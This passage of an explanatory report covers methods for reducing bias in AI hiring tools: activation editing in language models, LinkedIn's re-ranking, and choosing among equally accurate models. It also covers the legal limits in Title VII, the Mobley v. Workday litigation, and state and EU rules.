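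These results fit those of Karvonen and Marks, whose four instructions worked with simple prompts but failed once the prompt described a real company. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, but the employer has to test it in the full prompt used for screening and retest it after any edit to that prompt.

### Removing race and gender inside the model

The method that Karvonen and Marks used on the résumés with college affiliations edits the model's internal numbers, called activations. Each layer of the model produces a long list of them for every piece of the text. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in these lists, so that moving along it makes the text "more male" or "more female" to the model. The method finds that direction and moves every applicant to the same point on it:

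1. Give the model invented scenarios that differ in the person's race or gender, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary widely anyway don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction, u.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
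4. When the model reads a real application, replace each activation v with v′.

For one trait, the replacement is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts the difference between that value and the midpoint. To correct for race and gender together, the method subtracts one such term for each.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 3 and 1 along u, so b is 2. An applicant's activation of (3, 2) lies at 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 along u. The formula subtracts (3.4 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (2.16, 0.88), which lies at 2. The part of the activation at right angles to u does not change.

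The table shows results for four open models, averaged over the four anti-discrimination instructions. The prompts included Meta's company description. All the original gaps favoured Black applicants. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap in points, before and after | Applicants accepted, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6, then 0.6 | 39.7%, then 32.9% | 79.9%, then 79.8% |
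| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3, then 0.2 | 53.5%, then 67.0% | 73.2%, then 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8, then 0.5 | 83.1%, then 86.7% | 77.3%, then 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1, then 0.5 | 79.6%, then 79.3% | 75.7%, then 75.2% |

This remedy had the largest measured effect of any described here for language models. The directions came from invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés. An earlier attempt on two small models, cited by Karvonen and Marks, removed only about half the bias and generalized poorly to new prompts.

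The change failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. With one of the four instructions, for example, Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

The edit also changed acceptance rates in ways that closing the gap doesn't explain. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants. Afterwards, it accepted 67% of both. Mistral Small still accepted about 33% of white applicants, but its rate for Black applicants fell from 46% to the same level. The paper attributes most of these shifts to the correction of bias, but Gemma's extra acceptances suggest that the edit also made that model less strict. Nobody checked whether the models still picked the better applicants, which MMLU doesn't measure.

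The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that runs an open model can use it, but one that sends résumés to GPT or Claude over the internet can't. The experiment covered only race, comparing Black and white candidates, and gender, comparing men and women. Age and disability would need their own directions, and nobody knows yet whether those would work as well.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking

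Re-ranking changes the order of a model's results without changing the model. The best-documented case is LinkedIn, where recruiters search for people to contact. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes the algorithm that Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi built there.

The algorithm starts from a target, which at LinkedIn was the gender mix of everyone who met the recruiter's search criteria. Suppose that 60% of them are men and 40% are women. At every place k in the list, the number of women so far must be at least 0.4 × k, rounded down, and at most 0.4 × k, rounded up. The same rule applies to men with 0.6. The algorithm fills the list from the top:

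- If a group is about to fall below its minimum, it takes that group's highest-scoring remaining person.
- Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining person from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose the best men score 95, 93, 91, 90, 88, 86, 85 and 84, and the best women 89, 87, 82 and 80.

| Place | By score alone | Women required so far | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
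| 1 | Man, 95 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 93 | 0 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | Man, 91 | 1 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | Man, 90 | 1 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | Woman, 89 | 2 | Woman, 87 |
| 6 | Man, 88 | 2 | Man, 90 |
| 7 | Woman, 87 | 2 | Man, 88 |
| 8 | Man, 86 | 3 | Woman, 82 |
| 9 | Man, 85 | 3 | Man, 86 |
| 10 | Man, 84 | 4 | Woman, 80 |

The list now has six men and four women instead of eight and two. Its average score falls from 88.8 to 88.1, and the men who scored 85 and 84 lose their places to women who scored 82 and 80. This corrects a mistake if the scores undervalue women, but otherwise the recruiter gets a slightly weaker list and the two men miss a chance.

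In 2018 LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, giving a random half of them re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimum for both genders throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended the algorithm to all users of the product.

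Geyik and colleagues also measured how far the worse-represented gender fell short in the top 100, using the logarithm of its actual share divided by its target share. The average was −0.259 before re-ranking and −0.011 after. The paper specifies the natural logarithm, which makes −0.259 about 77% of the target, but its worked example appears to use base 10, which would make it 55%. Either way, the shortfall after re-ranking was under 3%.

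The engineers preferred re-ranking to correcting the data or the training process because it works with any model and can run last, after other rules have removed people from the list. But the test measured accepted messages, not hires or job performance. The target also depends on the recruiter's criteria. If a search requires ten years without a break and so excludes many women, the algorithm reproduces the mix of those who remain. With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, this version can miss the minimum for some groups.

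Those results are old, and LinkedIn's current system is less well documented. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's involvement, and inferred gender from first names. In nearly every search for a specific position, women were under-represented in the top 25, but the difference had almost vanished by about the 75th place. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that LinkedIn still re-ranks by group.

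The 2019 rule allows some shortfall near the top. In the ten-place list, women's share never exceeds 40% and is below it at eight of the ten places, because the algorithm adds a lower-scoring woman only when the minimum requires it. Still, the shortfall the audit measured in the top 100 was significantly worse than the −0.011 LinkedIn had reported. Women also dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 from one day to the next more often than men, by about seven percentage points, a difference that a single day's list can't show.

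The audit used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that shows only people within the account holder's extended network, so the full product may produce different results. The audit's comparison with LinkedIn's figure is based on 12 searches.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can usually choose among several models. Changing the features, the training sample or the random starting point produces another model that may be just as accurate overall but select different people. A central point of Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) is that there is no single correct model from which a fairer one departs. A developer can train 20 models, discard those that predict less well, and use whichever of the rest has the smallest disparity. The name-swap results from Gao and colleagues support this idea for language models too, since they showed clear gaps in some models and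 none in others.

This remedy doesn't appear to reduce accuracy, but the measured improvement in the impact ratio can be due to chance. Suppose all 20 models have a true impact ratio of 0.75, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show a ratio of about 0.84 and seem to pass the four-fifths rule. The developer therefore has to measure the chosen model again on applicants whose data weren't used to choose it.

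*When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that disparate impact law gives developers a reason to look for less discriminatory designs, because a system that harms a protected group is unlawful if such a design exists. That reason weakens as federal agencies withdraw from enforcing the doctrine.

### The limit in section 703(l)

Title VII also limits how employers may reduce bias. Section 703(l), in the U.S. Code (2011), forbids them to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision doesn't cover age or disability. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport*, which Bent discusses, a court found it unlawful to separate applicants' test scores by race and sex.

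The clearest violations would be adding five points to every woman's test score or passing women at 65 and men at 70. Re-ranking by gender comes close. In the ten-place list, the man with 85 would have kept his place if he had been a woman. A defendant would have to argue that a résumé score isn't a "test", which the provision doesn't define, or that a search result isn't a selection. The second argument is weaker for an employer that re-ranks its own applicants than for LinkedIn, where recruiters search among people who haven't applied.

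Scholars disagree about changes made before anyone applies. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", with serious legal risks. Their argument rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds public employers directly, and on university admissions cases that bar fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. Bent uses the same term for methods that take race into account in training. On this view, penalizing a model for racial differences during training makes race a factor in who gets hired, even if the finished model never receives an applicant's race.

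*Race-Aware Algorithms* disputes this starting point, arguing that correcting unrepresentative data or redefining what the model predicts isn't discrimination and needs no special justification, because it removes an unfair obstacle for everyone and prefers no individual over another. Nobody loses a score that was rightfully theirs, it says, because no score existed before the developer made those choices. The article accepts that some methods are probably unlawful, and it considers the law unclear on models that receive an applicant's race when they make a prediction.

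The second argument is more convincing for correcting labels and for dropping a feature unrelated to the job. It is weaker for a training penalty strong enough to force equal selection rates regardless of applicants' qualifications, because the developer has then fixed the racial result in advance. The activation method falls between these cases because it changes how each real application is processed, but it applies the same formula to everyone and never receives the applicant's race or sex.

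Suppose the payroll clerk is a woman who lost six points for a break in her work history and scores 66, below the cut-off of 70. If the employer adds five points because she is a woman, she passes with 71, and a man with the same résumé fails with 66. If the employer instead finds, before opening the vacancy, that breaks don't predict performance and removes them from the model, both score 72 and pass.

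## Who is legally responsible: Mobley v. Workday and the new rules

An employer may not know that a score it buys penalises career breaks, and the vendor that built the score does not do the hiring. US law holds employers responsible for the selection methods they use, including those they buy. The main question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether applicants can also hold the vendor responsible. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. So far, the court has ruled on which claims can go ahead and who can join them.

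### The complaint

Derek Mobley sued Workday on February 21, 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was working as a contractor in a role he says had the same requirements. He sent another application to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

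According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* in January 2024 because it didn't show why the employment statutes covered Workday or which practice had caused a disparity. Mobley filed a more detailed complaint a month later.

Lin ruled on that version in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. She relied on the number and variety of the rejections, their timing, and Mobley's claims about biased training data.

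A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. The plaintiffs' figures for 2024 imply one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, if employers decided independently, an average applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But if employers offered the jobs Mobley wanted to only 2% of applicants, the chance would be 13%. Also, most people who send 100 applications are people employers keep rejecting, whether for good or bad reasons.

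The 1:50 a.m. email suggests that a program made the decision, but the program could have been applying a knockout rule rather than an AI score. Chang, a legal scholar, writes in *Algorithm as Agent* that the rejections often came within minutes, and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened the file. The essay cites the plaintiffs' complaint and the 2024 order, so this claim is also an allegation.

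### When a vendor is an employer's agent

The federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination each define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this wording makes employers liable for what their agents do but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. It relied on a 1993 appeals court ruling that individual supervisors can't be sued under two of these statutes.

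Lin rejected the argument because Workday had raised it too late, and she thought it was wrong in any case. The 1993 ruling protected individual employees with limited resources, whom their employer could easily control. Workday is a large company, and nobody had alleged that its customers tightly controlled its algorithms.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, while the employers using it don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the vendor weren't liable either, it appeared that nobody would be.

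Lin's test is whether the employer has handed over a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. It makes no difference whether a person or a program performs it. In an older case, an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable as an agent for using life-expectancy tables that gave men higher pensions. Lin wrote that under Workday's reasoning, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

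The test excludes most software. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program only carried out the employer's choice. For the same reason, a vendor probably isn't liable for a knockout rule the employer wrote. A score that the vendor's own model produces is much closer to what Lin described.

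Mobley couldn't sue Workday as an employment agency, because an agency finds candidates for employers and he had found the jobs himself. His claims of intentional discrimination also failed, because he offered no facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate, and knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect isn't enough. Judge Lin left room for the plaintiffs to revive those claims if they find evidence of intent.

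### The three features and the alleged proxies

The case now concerns three features. Workday built Candidate Skills Match into its recruiting software. It acquired the other two, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024, according to lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the firm Duane Morris in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

| Feature | What it does | How an applicant could lose out |
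|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then grades the match as strong, good, fair or low | The recruiter sees a low grade |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits the vacancy | The recruiter sees a poor match |
| Fetch | Suggests people for open jobs, including past applicants | The recruiter never sees the person's name |

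Candidate Skills Match can also return "unable to score" for an application, which might happen when the parser has garbled the résumé. Fetch raises a different legal question from the other two because it suggests people for open jobs, which resembles the work of an employment agency. But Lin had permanently dismissed the employment-agency theory a year before she brought the HiredScore features into the case.

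The plaintiffs say the tools can infer protected traits from proxies. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College and his graduation year, 1995. Lin found it plausible that software could infer from these that he was Black and over 40. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has survived cancer and has asthma. She alleges that the tools can detect medical leave, employment gaps and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

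Whether these proxies matter depends on what data each feature uses. If Candidate Skills Match uses only the skills it extracts, as Workday says, the name of a college and the dates of a leave shouldn't affect the grade. Skills can still be proxies, since an older applicant may list software that younger ones never learned. The plaintiffs also claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, according to the Black Information Network. Workday disputes this.

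In June 2026, Workday told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits." This again addresses only a claim of disparate treatment.

### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead for a much larger group. In a collective action, people in a similar position can join a lawsuit, but each has to opt in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". This means that:

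- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received that result, or Workday's software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday argued that the group had no members, because its software doesn't recommend anybody. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" (ML is machine learning), and to the grades that Candidate Skills Match produces. Someone with a "low" grade could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left it to the two sides to work out whether a "fair" or "good" grade would count too.

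The group excludes anyone whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen. Lin compared that use of Workday to using a spreadsheet.

Members of the collective can seek an order to stop the practice if they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they were qualified for every job, though qualifications may matter later, when the court considers what each person lost.

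The order does not show that the claim is true. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test that Mobley met as a low bar. The order's only effect is that people receive a notice inviting them to join the case. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might receive the notice. Lin replied that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to tell fewer people about the case. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*, and more than 15,000 did.

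### The rulings of 2026

The plaintiffs had to file their motion for a class action by January 16, 2026. One week before the deadline, they asked for six more months. In *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not demanded records from any of them. Lin cancelled the deadline and told the lawyers to explain how they would finish the work.

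On March 6, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, by the employment lawyer Bussing, describes the ruling as routine and Workday's arguments as weak. Bussing is right that the order changed little in the case, but Workday's argument against applicants' claims is stronger than she suggests. The full federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have both held that applicants can't bring such claims, HR Dive reports. Those circuits include Illinois and Florida, where federal trial courts would have to dismiss the claim that Lin allowed.

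Workday asked to appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit, the court above Lin, before the case went further. Lin refused in July because an early appeal wouldn't bring the case closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). So the plaintiffs could win on age at trial and lose this point on appeal years later. Even if the claim survives, a defendant can justify an age disparity under federal law by showing that it comes from a reasonable factor other than age. That is easier than proving business necessity, the defence to a claim about race or sex.

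The March order also dismissed Hughes's disability claim because the complaint didn't explain how the software could detect cancer or asthma. The plaintiffs then added the allegations about medical leave and treatment patterns, and Lin let the claim proceed on June 22 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She decided only whether the plaintiffs had permission to add those details, not whether Workday's tools use medical leave.

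The June ruling also allowed claims under California's civil rights law, including claims by people who live outside California. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in an unlawful decision. The plaintiffs can therefore try to hold Workday responsible without first proving a case against hundreds of employers.

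Lin rejected two additions the plaintiffs had made without permission: an Asian American plaintiff's claim of race discrimination, and a theory that Workday is liable because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

### Who was scored, and what caused the rejections

On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action on behalf of Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. People who fit a class definition are usually included unless they opt out, so the class could be far larger than the age collective. Workday replied on November 10, opposing the class in one filing and asking Lin to break up the age collective in another, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026).

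Workday first argues that, for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Only 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had turned on one of the three features, and nearly 500 had not. If they are typical, more than four in five employers had no relevant AI running when the applications arrived.

Applicants can't see which features an employer has turned on, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder. Workday can see this, and it told the court in 2025 that it could also look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match grade if the customer agreed. The missing evidence may therefore exist in records the plaintiffs don't have, but those records wouldn't help anyone who applied only to employers with the features off.

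The second dispute is about causation. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features, and that their expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. The matching outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem, because an applicant can be rejected everywhere with or without bias. Suppose every employer is like the invented one, which interviews 7% of group B applicants with biased software and would interview 10% with fair software. A group B applicant who applies to 20 such employers would get no interviews 23% of the time with biased software and 12% of the time with fair software. Both figures are high enough that applicants couldn't tell from their own rejections whether the software was biased.

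Mobley's hundred rejections have the same weakness. Better evidence would be an outcome audit of the grades and a count of how often recruiters advanced people with each grade.

But the records the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert didn't analyse age, the only claim in the collective. In 2025 Lin had suggested that graduation years could stand in for ages. Employers hold those records, however, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Maatman and colleagues report that when the plaintiffs asked customers for the data, some told them to get it from Workday. The plaintiffs made this worse by waiting, since they could have started asking customers in October 2025.

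Workday's third argument is that its customers control the hiring decisions, so the court would have to decide for each job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent. Lin had already rejected part of this argument in 2025, when she wrote that a tool can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. Her view is reasonable, given the experiments in which people followed biased recommendations. But a grade that a recruiter never opened can't have harmed anyone, and recruiters at some employers probably relied on the grades more than those at others.

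Workday's strongest point may be that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. Lin allowed the collective because the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy, and she said Workday could later show that its AI doesn't work uniformly. If Workday shows this, she could break up the collective or divide it by feature.

The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027. Lin will look at the evidence more strictly than she did in 2025, but the question will still be whether people can sue together. If she breaks up the collective, its members can sue individually, but few people would do that over a rejected job application.

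### Cases against Sirius XM and Eightfold

*Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in a federal court in Michigan in August 2025, is a suit against an employer. Arshon Harper, a Black applicant who represented himself, alleges that the broadcaster rejected him for about 150 jobs with the help of screening software from the vendor iCIMS. He says the software used proxies for race, such as schools and postcodes. Suing one employer avoids some of the problems in *Mobley*, because the plaintiff does not have to prove that a vendor was an agent and the employer has its own applicants' records. But a ruling would have little bearing on other companies that use the same software.

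In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified outside sources, used AI to build reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, and ranked them by "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive. The case doesn't depend on discrimination. HR Dive described it as ongoing in March 2026.

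The plaintiffs argue that consumer-reporting law covers these reports, as it covers credit reports and background checks. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer has to tell an applicant that it will obtain such a report and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer has to provide a copy. The applicant can then dispute mistakes with the company that wrote the report.

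If the argument succeeds, it would help people whom an anti-discrimination lawsuit can't. The payroll clerk whose employment dates disappeared in the parser could see the error and have it corrected, whatever group the clerk belongs to. But the court may decide that a score based mainly on the applicant's own résumé isn't a consumer report. The law also wouldn't address a score based on accurate information that still puts one group at a disadvantage.

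### Less federal enforcement

Federal agencies are unlikely to bring cases like Mobley's. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the EEOC's plan to withdraw its guidelines follow the same policy.

The change has a limited effect because the EEOC had done little about hiring software. Even before the order, it had never sued an employer over the use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The law firm apparently doesn't count the iTutorGroup case, which involved an alleged simple age cut-off. However, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. Applicants can still sue, but they now have to pay for experts and data analysis without an agency's help.

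### State and European rules

Several states have passed their own rules, and the European Union regulates hiring software as a high-risk use of AI.

| Rule | Who has duties | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's civil rights regulations | Employers, and agents that recruit or screen for them | Don't use an automated system that discriminates; keep its data for four years | October 1, 2025 |
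| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Don't use AI with a discriminatory effect, or postcodes as a proxy; give notice that AI is in use | January 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers | Accept that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim; later, disclose details of the tool | October 1, 2026; disclosure from October 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Vendors and employers | Vendors manage risks, check training data for bias and document the system; employers assign trained people to oversee it and inform applicants | Originally August 2, 2026 |

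California's rules are the closest to Lin's reasoning in *Mobley*. They define an agent as someone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, and list screening applicants as an example. They also require employers to keep data for four years, which addresses the problem that has held up the age claim, because those records are needed to compare groups.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's law covers any tool whose rank, score or recommendation "meaningfully alters" an employment decision. That is broader than New York City's audit law, which can exempt a tool if the recruiter gives other criteria at least as much weight. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants a tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people. Most of Mobley's 15,000 fellow plaintiffs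 still lack at least some of this information.

Mills calls Connecticut's ban on the AI defence the strictest liability provision in any state. The ban probably changes little for disparate impact claims, where blaming the software was never a good defence. It could matter more in a case like Lin's hypothetical, where the employer doesn't know that the vendor's tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges.

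Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, SB 24-205, which would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. In March 2026 HR Dive expected it to take effect at the end of June, but on May 14 the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced it. Some later accounts, including Mills's, attribute the old law's duty of reasonable care to the new one. Employers should rely on the text of SB 26-189 for their duties, because a compliance plan written for the 2024 law may address the wrong obligations.

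The EU's AI Act requires vendors to assess and document their systems before selling them, whereas in the United States the main legal risk to a vendor is a lawsuit afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so companies that sell or use such tools in Europe need to check the current version of the Act for the start date.

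Several of these rules give employers and vendors a reason to test for bias. In California, evidence of such testing, or the lack of it, can count for or against an employer in a discrimination case. Connecticut's civil rights commission is allowed, but not required, to consider it too. But *Mobley* has also given companies a reason to keep their results secret. In May 2026 the magistrate judge ruled that Workday didn't have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday kept this protection even though it had publicly stated that it tests its products.

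Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to organise their testing in the same way. A company that does so will find it hard to use the results in its defence, since relying on them in court would normally mean handing them over. An employer choosing a vendor should therefore ask to see the test results rather than accept a statement that the vendor has tested its product.
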